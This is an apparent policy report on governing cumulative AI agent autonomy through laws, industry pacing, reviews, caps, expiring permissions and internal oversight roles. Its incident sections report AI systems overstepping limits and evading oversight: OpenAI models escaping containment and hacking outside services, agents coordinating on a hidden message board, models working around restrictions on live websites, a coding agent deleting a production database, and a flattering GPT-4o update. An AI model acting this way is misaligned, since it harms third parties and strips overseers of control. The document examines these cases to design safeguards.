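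Anthropic supported SB 53 and the RAISE Act as transparency laws. In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency was no longer enough. He wants qualified third parties to test powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release, an approach modeled on aviation safety.

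Anthropic (2026) published an *Advanced AI Framework* with the essay. Under the framework, developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, and more often if AI progress accelerates. An independent evaluator with access to the unredacted report would publish a review of it. A government agency could seek fines, stop further releases and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent overreach, the agency might have to go to court, and it could act only on listed violations, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe.

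This scheme addresses permissions only indirectly. The risk report would cover all of a developer's public models together, but the changes it must discuss are changes in capability since the previous report. A developer would also have to produce a system card, a document on a particular model, when it deployed a model under materially weaker safeguards than an earlier one of comparable or greater ability. Removing human approval could count as weakening a safeguard, and the comparison may be with any earlier model, so January's agent could serve as the baseline. But the duty arises when a developer deploys a model, so twelve changes to the settings of the same model might never trigger it.

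On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They were concerned about how fast AI systems might come to build better ones. That depends partly on how much research companies let agents do unattended, so tools that measured this across companies would also help reviewers of AI autonomy.

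In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for slower improvement in capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. His November sequel, on legislation, proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, but he opposes a general pause. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the essay also disclosed a delay in training at Anthropic.

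Blocking a training run limits how strong models become, but not what existing agents may do. Outside testing would address autonomy only if the testers examined the permissions around a model as well as the model itself. The waiting period is the part of the plan closest to an autonomy rule, because it makes a developer wait before using a model it already has for one especially consequential kind of work. A company could use those weeks to re-baseline its internal agents, but afterward it could add permissions one at a time as before. Permissions added to the same model over a year would not trigger the wait at all.

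### Liability as an alternative

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his "AI czar", thinks developers should restrain themselves. He believes fear of AI is "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He would rely on product liability rather than an approval regime, and he told the companies that they could slow down without asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

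This argument works well for ordinary accidents. If courts made the same company bear more than 45% of the $10 million in harm, instead of 30%, withdrawing the permissions would save it more than the cost of the review and the lost profit, so it would withdraw them out of self-interest. No regulator would have to define an autonomy grant or choose a baseline. The rule would also apply to a startup that builds an agent on someone else's model. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not cover such a startup because it has trained no frontier model.

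Liability works less well when victims cannot trace the harm, when they have signed away the right to sue, or when the damage exceeds what the company is worth. Europe's new product liability rules, which take effect on 9 December 2026, will provide some evidence. They make producers of defective software liable without proof of fault, and they compensate individuals for injury and for damage to private property, among other things. A business whose agent emailed the wrong price list to every customer would still have to rely on its contract. Given suitable rules, courts could therefore keep many office agents in check, but they offer poor protection against the catastrophes that the state laws address.

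### Who writes the rules, and whom they burden

Axios reported in December that Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a large company helps write rules that it can afford to follow but its smaller competitors cannot. In October, he had objected more specifically to a bill that Anthropic had drafted, which set the threshold for frontier models at 10²⁵ training operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

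Sacks has some support from people who favour regulation. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter warned that the same threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years, though they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. A second test can solve this problem. Anthropic's June framework would apply only to developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on research. If the bill keeps that test, it should exempt nearly all startups.

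Exempting small companies has its own drawback. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on cooperation between developers, found a tension between making rules proportional to risk and treating small businesses and open-source developers as almost untouchable. Under that draft, someone who released a risky model for anyone to download could have faced lighter testing duties than a company that kept the same model on its own servers, where it could still intervene. The mismatch could be worse for autonomy, because a firm with twenty employees can give an agent as many permissions as a firm with twenty thousand.

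Whether a rule on autonomy would protect large companies depends on its form. As with a pact between companies, a rule that limits how far each company can expand autonomy from its own baseline would favour those that already allow the most. A common cap would favour newcomers, although the paperwork would still burden them more than large companies. The charge that large companies would shape the rule to their own advantage is a good reason for somebody other than Anthropic to draft it, but a weaker reason to have no rule.

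### Fixing a measure too early

Anthropic's own history shows the risk of setting a rule before the science is ready. Anthropic gave up its three-month testing interval after a year because hurrying the tests made them poor. If a legislature had copied the 2023 policy into law, every developer would have had to keep running hurried tests until the legislature amended it. Amodei concedes in the June essay that regulators often lack the information they need. He thinks laws written in 2023 and 2024 could easily have imposed pointless requirements while missing the most important risks.

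He answers that the four risks he wants to regulate have since become clear. By the same standard, it is too early for a legal cap on accumulated autonomy, because nobody has settled how to measure it. A disclosure law may already be reasonable, though. It could require developers to publish what their agents may do without approval and how often they do it, and the figures would show whether a cap made sense and where to set it.

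Legislators can also leave the details to someone who can change them. The experts behind the Code wanted a review about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases, but a product like auto mode changes faster than that. SB 53 avoids the problem by letting each developer decide what counts as a substantial modification, so twelve small grants can escape the law. It might be better for the law to set the review dates and the baseline, and for a standards body to maintain the measure.

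### China and models that anyone can download

Bessent objected that China would not join a pause. The same objection applies to any American law that slows American developers while Chinese ones carry on, since American reviews cannot limit what Chinese laboratories let their own agents do. The objection is strongest for agents that developers use internally, because a rival with an almost equal model could use any delay in research to catch up.

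Laws can reach foreign developers more easily through their products. The RAISE Act applies to frontier models that anyone deploys or operates in New York, wherever the developer is based, and the EU's duties likewise depend on where a product is sold. A large Chinese company that sold an office agent in either place would in principle have the same obligations as OpenAI. Refusing an office agent a permission also sets a country back much less in a technological race than stopping a training run, the proposal Bessent rejected.

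Models with downloadable weights remain a gap. Once a business runs one on its own computers, the developer cannot see what the agent is allowed to do and cannot make its permissions expire. A strict law might send the least careful customers to these models. If agents running on these models cause twice as much harm per task, the condition d × k < 1 means that the law backfires once more than half of the affected work moves to them.

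The EU Code already makes some allowance for this problem by exempting developers from the security commitment for any model weaker than one anybody can download. This exemption applies marginal risk analysis, and it makes sense for theft, since a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. It would make less sense for permissions, as the earlier example of the deleted files showed. For self-hosted agents, a law would have to place the duty on the business that runs them.

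### Autonomy that customers choose

Customers decide much of an agent's autonomy, as the habits of experienced Claude Code users show. A law that counted only the autonomy a developer grants would leave out customers' decisions. But holding the developer responsible for every customer's settings would punish it for choices it did not make, and might lead it to remove options that careful customers use well.

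The EU Code deals with this better than the state laws do, because it treats a material change in how people use a model as a reason to update the report, even if the developer has done nothing. Developers also have more influence than the objection suggests, because they decide which modes exist and which one is the default. When Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions, it changed the level of supervision for everyone who leaves the settings alone. A rule on defaults and available modes would cover those decisions, and employers could remain responsible for the permissions they turn on themselves.

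### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026), strong AI legislation has become much more likely. President Trump would still have to sign it, and his administration has dismissed the companies' request for an antitrust exemption. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's latest proposals met with a "chilly reception outside Anthropic".

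A federal law could also weaken existing rules by overriding state law. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks Congress to leave state law in place unless the federal law is at least as strong as the company's own framework. If Congress replaced SB 53 and the RAISE Act with something weaker, developers could be freed from having to report on internal use and follow their own frameworks. Those two requirements are the provisions in American law that could most easily be expanded into an autonomy review.

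The main federal proposals concern how capable models are, so regulators that already have powers could probably act sooner. The office that will administer the RAISE Act can make rules, and from 2028 it may recommend changes to the law in its yearly report. It could try to have developers list, in their summaries on internal use, every permission they have given their agents since a fixed date. The EU's AI Office could ask for the same list in the six-monthly reports. Reading these lists would take staff, and the experts who drafted the Code thought that the AI Office's safety unit needed to grow to 100 people to do the work it already had.

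## What a review, a cap or a sunset costs the developer that adopts it

Whether a developer needs an industry pact or a law depends first on what it would lose by acting alone. People who think one company can manage tend to have the cost of an audit in mind, while people who doubt it are thinking of customers leaving for a rival. Which group is right depends on whether the developer adopts a review, a cap or a sunset.

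### Four kinds of cost

In the earlier test for a selfish developer, sH > c + r, c is the cost of the review and r is the lost profit. The developer can lose profit through delay, through sales that go to a rival offering the missing feature, and through customers who leave when it withdraws a feature they use.

| Cost | Review that only assesses | Autonomy cap | Feature sunset |
|---|---|---|---|
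| Staff and computing | At each review | At each review, plus a running count of the total | At each renewal |
| Delay | Short, if new grants wait for the review | Open-ended, once the cap is full | Little for new grants |
| Sales lost to a rival | None | Yes, once the cap is full | Yes, after a grant expires |
| Customers lost to a withdrawal | None | Only if the developer revokes an old grant to make room | Yes, if a grant expires while people still use it |

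Reviews need not delay grants much. Suppose the company with twelve grants a year stops issuing them for two weeks during each half-yearly review. The freezes cover four weeks in 52, so they delay about one grant a year, by a week on average. The cap in the same example might delay the ninth grant for years.

The paperwork for sunsets grows with the number of permissions. A developer with 24 permissions that each last six months would make 48 decisions a year to renew them all. At five staff-days each, those renewals would occupy one person full time. Most developers could spare one person, so letting a permission lapse is a greater burden than the paperwork.

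Withdrawing a permission probably costs a developer more than never granting it, because customers build their work around what an agent already does. Suppose 20,000 business customers, each worth $1,000 a year in profit, would use a certain permission. If the developer never offers it and 1% of them go to a rival, it loses $200,000 a year. If it offers the permission, then withdraws it and 5% leave, it loses $1 million a year. These figures are invented, and no developer seems to have published the real percentages.

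The evidence on staff is slightly better. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. If each costs the company $500,000 a year, which is a guess, that comes to $75 million a year, plus the loss of the products they would have built. But those engineers were securing Anthropic's systems in general. A review is a much smaller job, and needs people who can list permissions, read logs and estimate harm.

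### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused work on its most advanced models twice in 2026. These pauses are the best evidence of what a developer loses by voluntarily holding back, although they mainly stopped research and did not take permissions away from customers.

The background to the first was an incident in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. On 7 August OpenAI determined that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. It announced on 18 August that it had paused some reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

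| | August | September |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The July hack and early evidence about Astra | A research model gained limited internet access from a restricted training environment |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models |
| Length | Two weeks | 20 September to 1 October |
| What stayed on hold | The largest planned reinforcement learning run, and many uses of Astra that did not yet meet new security rules | The training run of the model involved, which OpenAI planned to replace with a fresh one |
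| What rivals did | Anthropic said it did not need to pause | Several had endorsed a slower pace, but none appears to have announced a matching halt |

OpenAI continued smaller training runs and work on customer products in August, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. She writes that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety, and that its framework had committed it to a pause at the Critical level. The company was therefore partly keeping an earlier promise. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that it was also rewriting the framework at the time.

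Anthropic had said four days earlier that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. On the same day, it made auto mode the default in Claude Code for most subscribers. OpenAI was holding back its research models while its closest rival gave a popular agent more autonomy. Both companies were preparing to go public, which would have made falling behind especially unwelcome.

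The second pause followed a failure of the new safeguards. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown did not work. The run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI would not resume work until it had checked its fixes and tried to break them in further tests. By November it had a central system that could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

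### The price of monitoring

The only measured overhead that OpenAI has published from this period is for computing. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models (inference compute), though the figure varies a lot between kinds of work. If a developer's computing capacity is fixed, a 20% overhead reduces the monitored work it can do by about 17% (1/1.2 ≈ 0.83). The effect on the whole company is smaller. If monitored inference takes up 30% of all its computing, the overhead equals 6% of the total.

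A cumulative autonomy review could use much less compute, because reviewers can check a sample. If they ran equally compute-intensive checks on a random 5% of what the agents had done, the overhead would be about 1% of the agents' inference compute. This estimate is rough because some of OpenAI's detectors read a model's internal activity while it runs and could not work from ordinary logs afterwards.

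Staff also have to write the review. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the second pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A company that already writes such documents could reuse parts of them, so a review of its internal agents would take less staff time than at a company starting from nothing.

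### Did OpenAI lose ground?

OpenAI said in August that its security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In November, Constantin reports, Altman and Brockman complained that the second pause had hurt the company competitively. Neither statement included a figure. By then OpenAI was also asking for rules that would bind its rivals, which gave it a reason to emphasise what it had lost by acting alone. Altman had been more positive in September. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports his view that shifting focus to safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence in US developers.

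The limited sales evidence doesn't suggest that the first pause did much damage. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and described stronger safeguards for release. OpenAI had launched the model by 11 September, when *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. Astra was so popular that OpenAI wanted to keep enough capacity for existing subscribers.

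When a company turns customers away because it is short of computing, the chips it uses for monitoring can't serve subscribers, so safety work could directly reduce its sales. A training pause increases sales if the idle chips can serve customers. OpenAI has not said whether either of these happened.

None of this shows how the pauses alone affected OpenAI's revenue, customers or position, because in the same few weeks it also launched a major model, lost several senior safety staff and had to explain a series of security incidents. Its rivals were putting resources into safety too, and a developer's position depends on how much it gives up relative to them. It is hard to say whether OpenAI fell behind Anthropic if it lost two weeks and Anthropic lost the work of 150 product engineers.

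The pauses show that a leading developer can stop some of its most important work for about two weeks and still launch a product that sells out. They are weaker evidence about a cap, which could keep a feature off the market for years. OpenAI could also end each pause once it was satisfied with its own fixes, but a strict cap would still apply after the company decided that a new permission was safe.

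### Withdrawing autonomy inside a company

OpenAI's first response to the July hack resembled re-baselining more than either pause did, because it in effect revoked a whole class of permissions and made each use qualify again. OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way of executing code, then decided case by case which other work could safely resume. In mid-August, a significant number of Astra's uses were still on hold, and OpenAI was prioritizing safety and alignment work. A cumulative review would also have assessed whether all the restored uses were acceptable together.

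OpenAI had already withdrawn autonomy from one model that year. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company gave some staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods, then suspended access because the model kept trying to get around restrictions where earlier models had stopped. OpenAI built new tests from the failures it had seen, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that looks at a whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. Within a single task, steps that were each acceptable had sometimes led to something nobody would have approved, just as a series of separate grants of autonomy can.

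OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It had spent engineering time and gone without the model for a period. The safeguards also caused some unnecessary interruptions, because OpenAI had deliberately made the first version cautious. A developer can probably accept these drawbacks when the users are its own employees, since they cannot switch to a competitor.

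In October, Anthropic withdrew a permission much more broadly, suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Its report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October, disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic suspended access even though it described the impact as minimal. It had already cut off most outbound internet traffic from its systems, according to the September report in Fortune.

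Two weeks later OpenAI announced that its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes an "offline world" the company built for the purpose. A developer that does this has to build and maintain substitutes for the websites its models would otherwise use. Its tests may also become less realistic, which could make it harder to predict how an agent will behave on the real internet.

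Neither company has said how much its decision cost. But both withdrew much the same permission within a month of each other, apparently without an agreement, so neither gave the other much of an advantage. Both had recently had embarrassing incidents, which fits the case in the two-developer model where a developer holds back alone. Customers' agents kept their internet access, so the withdrawals gave no customer a reason to leave.

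### Taking something back from customers

No developer seems to have let an autonomy grant to its customers expire on a schedule. The closest comparisons are cases where AI companies withdrew other things their customers liked, and two of these are well known.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many people liked the older model's warmth, and some said they had lost a companion. Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and Altman promised plenty of notice before any later removal. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 after about two weeks' notice, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

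If GPT-4o had been a permission with an expiry date, OpenAI's first attempt to let it lapse would have failed within a week. The second attempt succeeded when only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used the model. That is still several hundred thousand people, and it probably understates how many wanted the model, because free users had not been able to choose it for six months. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many subscribers cancelled either time.

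Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, went further in October 2025, when it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. It first limited them to two hours of chat a day, then reduced the limit, and offered them other features such as interactive stories. The company said under-18s made up less than 10% of its users. It kept to the decision, but keeping the feature had also become expensive, because families of teenagers had sued the company and legislators were considering bans. There are no public figures for how many of these users left altogether or how many moved to a less careful service.

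Both withdrawals concerned chat, not autonomy, and much of the protest over GPT-4o came from emotional attachment. A business whose agent loses permission to email customers has a more practical problem, since it may have to hire someone to do that work. It may also have a contract it can invoke. But it has usually spent money connecting the agent to its systems, which makes it slower to leave. Announcing an expiry date when the permission first becomes available would help in either case, because customers could plan for it.

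At least one developer has narrowed an agent's access after launch. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit, a company whose software lets people build apps by describing them, deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones by default, and by offering a mode in which the agent can only plan and discuss. Two months later it raised $250 million at a valuation of $3 billion. The restriction evidently didn't ruin the company, but demand for coding agents was growing so quickly that Replit could have lost many customers without anyone outside noticing. Because the restriction removed a danger to customers, the case also offers little evidence of what would happen if a developer removed a permission they valued.

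### Whether restraint pays

The best evidence that restraint saves money is the cost of the incidents it might prevent. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing alone to investigate the July hack. A review that costs $0.5 million a year, as in the earlier example, would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of one such incident by 12.5 percentage points at the low estimate, or by 3.3 at the high one. Including the cost of engineers, lawyers, delayed research and the Senate investigation that followed would lower these break-even figures.

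A review might not have prevented the hack, however. OpenAI staff said in August that the agents had worked together for months beforehand, leaving notes for one another on a message board that employees didn't know about. Nobody had given them permission to do that, so reviewers who checked only the official list of permissions would have missed it. If they had also read the agents' logs, they would have had months to find it. That kind of review costs more, but the company would have to pay for it to get the savings.

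Restraint may also help a company keep its researchers. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that more researchers would have left OpenAI without the August pause. This is plausible, since several senior safety staff had recently left and skilled researchers can easily find work elsewhere. But it is one person's judgement, and nobody has compared departures before and after the pause.

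Companies sometimes say that business customers want limits on what agents can do, but there seems to be no published study of whether customers pay more for an agent with a cap or expiring permissions. Experienced Claude Code users skip approvals more often but also interrupt more often. This suggests demand for control over the agent, which is different from demand for limits that the developer imposes. A cap that each customer can set would probably sell better than one that applies to everyone, though it would restrain agents less.

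Insurers could eventually reward restraint more directly. Since January 2026, standard policy forms have allowed US insurers to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover, and a few specialist firms offer insurance for AI agents that pass an audit. If an autonomy cap reduced a company's expected insured losses by $1 million a year, a fairly priced premium should fall by about the same amount. An insurer would need several years of claims data on agents with different levels of autonomy to offer that discount. Such data hardly exists yet, and no insurer seems to advertise a lower premium for a cap or a sunset.

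Lawsuits probably also pushed Character.AI in the same direction, but they come after the harm, often years later, when the managers who granted a permission may have changed jobs.

The benefits therefore seem large enough to justify a review, and often to justify withdrawing a dangerous permission from agents inside the company. It is unknown whether they would justify taking a popular and fairly safe permission away from customers, and the evidence from product withdrawals suggests that a company would find it hard to stick to that decision.

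### What data would settle it

A developer could measure its customer losses with an experiment. It would choose a permission it was already thinking of ending, withdraw it from a random group of business accounts for three months, and compare their cancellation rate with that of accounts that kept it. If 2% of accounts normally cancel in that time, the developer would need about 3,800 accounts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 3% at the usual 5% significance level. The largest developers have enough customers to do this.

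The same experiment could measure part of the benefit. The developer would count incidents in both groups and check whether the first group had moved the affected work to a rival's agent. Serious incidents are rare, so the developer would need far more accounts or a longer trial to measure them, and might have to count near misses instead.

Lost sales are harder to measure, because a developer has little data on people who never became customers. It could launch a new permission in some countries several months before others and compare new subscriptions, provided that the countries had followed similar trends beforehand. Sales teams could also record which missing feature a lost customer mentioned, although customers may give a convenient reason instead of the true one.

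To measure delay, a developer would need to record each launch's planned date before a review begins and publish the actual date afterwards. For its pauses, OpenAI could still publish its earlier schedule for the training run it put on hold, along with the computing and staff time it diverted. An embedded assessor could check those figures and, if the schedule was too sensitive to publish, release only the totals.

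Even good data from one company would leave out how its rivals respond. A small trial gives rivals little reason to act, but if a developer withdrew a popular permission from everyone, rivals would probably advertise that they still offered it. The trial would therefore underestimate the developer's loss, especially where customers can switch easily.

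## Who inside a company would own and enforce the review

A developer that can afford a cumulative autonomy review still needs people to run it, and at least one of them must be able to refuse a permission that colleagues want to keep. The work divides into five jobs:

- recording every autonomy grant
- reviewing all the grants together against the baseline
- deciding which grants continue
- switching off a permission, sometimes within minutes
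- checking that the company did the other four

A company can have a review without giving its directors a reliable record of what passed it, as happened at OpenAI. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that Sam Altman had told OpenAI's board in 2022 that a safety board shared with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. When Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof, she found approval for only one.

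### Three lines of defence

Banks and many other large companies divide such work using the three lines of defence model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, helped to popularise. Managers who run the business are responsible for the risks they create. A separate risk or compliance function sets limits and challenges those managers. Internal audit checks both groups and reports to the board, so that the chief executive cannot easily suppress its findings.

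Jonas Schuett applied the model to AI developers in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2022), with research and product teams taking the role of the business managers. Schuett argues that the model could expose risks that nobody covers and help boards oversee management. Accumulated autonomy is a good example, because each product team knows about the autonomy it has granted but may never see the total.

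In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), Schuett adds that auditors could give the board a more accurate picture of risk and offer whistleblowers someone to contact. He also acknowledges that audits slow people down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the auditors may not know enough to recognise a bad practice.

Banks' experience is a warning against relying on the model alone. After the financial crisis, Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that the model had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security", with responsibilities blurred and risk and compliance staff lacking the status to challenge the people making money. For an autonomy review, the model makes it fairly clear that product teams should keep the record and internal audit should check it. It gives less guidance on who may overrule a product team,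 which is where most of the conflict would be.

### Who decides at the main developers

No major developer appears to have given anyone the job of reviewing accumulated autonomy. The nearest comparison is how developers handle severe risks from models. The last column of the table gives the closest role in the EU's Code of Practice.

| Job | Anthropic | OpenAI | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Staff experts draft the Risk Report | Staff write reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards | Executives who run research or products own the risk |
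| Review | Colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders, comment on the draft | The Safety Advisory Group assesses the remaining risk | An executive who runs neither research nor products supports and monitors the work |
| Decide | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate; the board may reverse the decision | The executives who own the risk |
| Stop | The governance rules name nobody for emergencies | Security staff respond to alerts, and a central system can halt research work | The executives who own the risk also respond to serious incidents |
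| Check | An outside review of procedure about once a year, plus internal reviews | A committee of the board | Auditors provide assurance, and a board committee or independent body oversees the whole |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer comes closest to a safety owner with real authority. The policy gives the officer the power to approve decisions on developing and deploying models, and makes the officer responsible for interpreting the rules and ensuring the work has enough resources. The officer and the chief executive jointly approve each Risk Report, then send it with the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company. If marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Trust must also approve the report, so managers cannot excuse a risk by pointing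 to rivals unless people outside management agree.

The policy has no rule for settling a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive. The officer may also have a conflict of interest. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the role to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Someone that senior can get leadership to listen, but a chief science officer also has an interest in the research that creates the risk. Under the EU Code, a different executive would monitor that risk.

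OpenAI separates advising from deciding more sharply. Its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of company leaders, recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI states that management can decide without the SAG, which has no power to "filibuster". Management also chooses the group's chair and appoints its members for one-year terms, so it could decline to reappoint a member who objected too often.

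The SAG decides whether the framework covers a doubtful case. This power would matter a great deal for autonomy, because whoever decides which new features are significant enough to reopen an assessment also decides whether twelve small grants of autonomy ever reach a reviewer.

These arrangements have been changing since the summer. In the first version of its framework, OpenAI gave the technical work to a single Preparedness team, which reported to the SAG. The Financial Times reported that the company disbanded this team at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denies this and says that leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Neither side disputes that senior staff now handle the work by subject. This division suits a cumulative autonomy review poorly, because a permission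 to email customers, for example, belongs to none of the three subjects. Probably nobody would be responsible for reviewing the combined effect of such permissions unless Jain's office took that on.

The decision rights may change too. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new framework was coming. In November, OpenAI described a three-stage process: research, use by staff and release to the public (summarised in the Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 日本時事新聞, 2026). A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. The SAG may examine these decisions, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them.

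When a model moves from research to staff use, it gains access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI now reviews this large grant of autonomy in advance, which is stricter than some earlier practice in the industry. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one developer reported that its external safety tests had finished only after broad internal deployment. But a model passes each gate once, so employees could give it another dozen permissions at the same stage without it having to pass another gate.

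Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, plans for handling a model with potentially dangerous capabilities go to bodies such as the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council or Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council, led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, also periodically reviews how the company applies the framework. Several councils may catch more problems than one, but the framework doesn't specify which has final authority. A product team could therefore take its plan to the council most likely to approve it, although there is no public evidence that any team has done so.

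### When safety advice meets a launch date

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter people and validate their doubts, anger and impulses. Automated tests had looked good and users in a small trial had liked the new version, but some expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches measured flattery, so managers had to weigh the testers' unease against the favourable results. They released the update, and OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

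OpenAI then acted quickly, and was much better at withdrawing the bad update than it had been at blocking its release. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

The case involved a model's personality rather than new permissions for an agent, but the cause was cumulative. OpenAI had combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It concluded that each change had looked beneficial on its own but that together they might have tipped the model into flattery. The company then promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the trial results were good. That gives testers' doubts more weight, although managers still decide how much.

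Safety staff had faced a firmer deadline with the original GPT-4o a year earlier. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests into a single week to meet a May launch date, and had invited employees to the launch party before the tests began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, though it admitted the launch was stressful for its teams. An autonomy review on fixed dates would avoid some of this pressure, because it would not hold up any single launch.

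An internal objection led Microsoft in 2022 to stop selling software that claimed to infer people's emotions, age and gender from their faces. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, wrote that experts inside and outside the company had pointed to the lack of scientific agreement about what emotions are. Microsoft closed these features to new customers that June and gave existing customers a year to stop using them. Customers of its facial recognition service also had a year to apply for continued access, and would lose it unless Microsoft approved.

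Microsoft therefore withdrew a feature from paying customers and made another expire by default. Neither was an autonomy grant, and both probably made up a tiny part of Microsoft's revenue. But unlike OpenAI's testers, the people who objected could rely on a written company standard that required products to be fit for their purpose, and they did not face a launch within days.

### The twelve-grant agent in December

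The office agent from the earlier example received one permission a month from January, each adding 5% to its expected harm. Suppose its developer caps autonomy at 1.5 times the January level and sets an expiry date for every grant. The company could assign the work as follows.

| Job | Who does it | What they do | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | The agent's product manager | Enters each grant before release, with its purpose and the way to switch it off | The release system blocks the change |
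| Review | Analysts who report to the head of safety | Compare December's agent with January's and finish by 1 December | All grants expire on 31 December |
| Decide | The head of safety | Renews, narrows or refuses each grant | The grant expires |
| Hear appeals | The chief executive below the cap; the board's risk committee above it | Rule in writing by 15 December | The refusal stands |
| Stop | The engineer on call | Switches off a permission after an incident | An automatic monitor makes the agent ask for approval again |
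| Check | Internal audit | Compares the record with the agent's real settings | The risk committee notices that a report is missing |

All the grants expire on 30 June and 31 December, whatever month they began, so that nobody renews them one at a time. In December all twelve come up for renewal together, and the analysts can set a new baseline for the agent.

Suppose the reviewers find good evidence for seven permissions, serious problems with two and unclear evidence about three. The head of safety renews the seven, which leaves expected harm at about 1.41 times the January level. The head of product appeals for two of the unclear ones, the permissions to email customers and to spend money. The chief executive can restore one of them, because that would raise the total to 1.48, which is within the limit the risk committee approved. Restoring both would raise it to 1.55, so the committee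 would have to decide whether the company should exceed that limit, which it can do without understanding every permission in detail.

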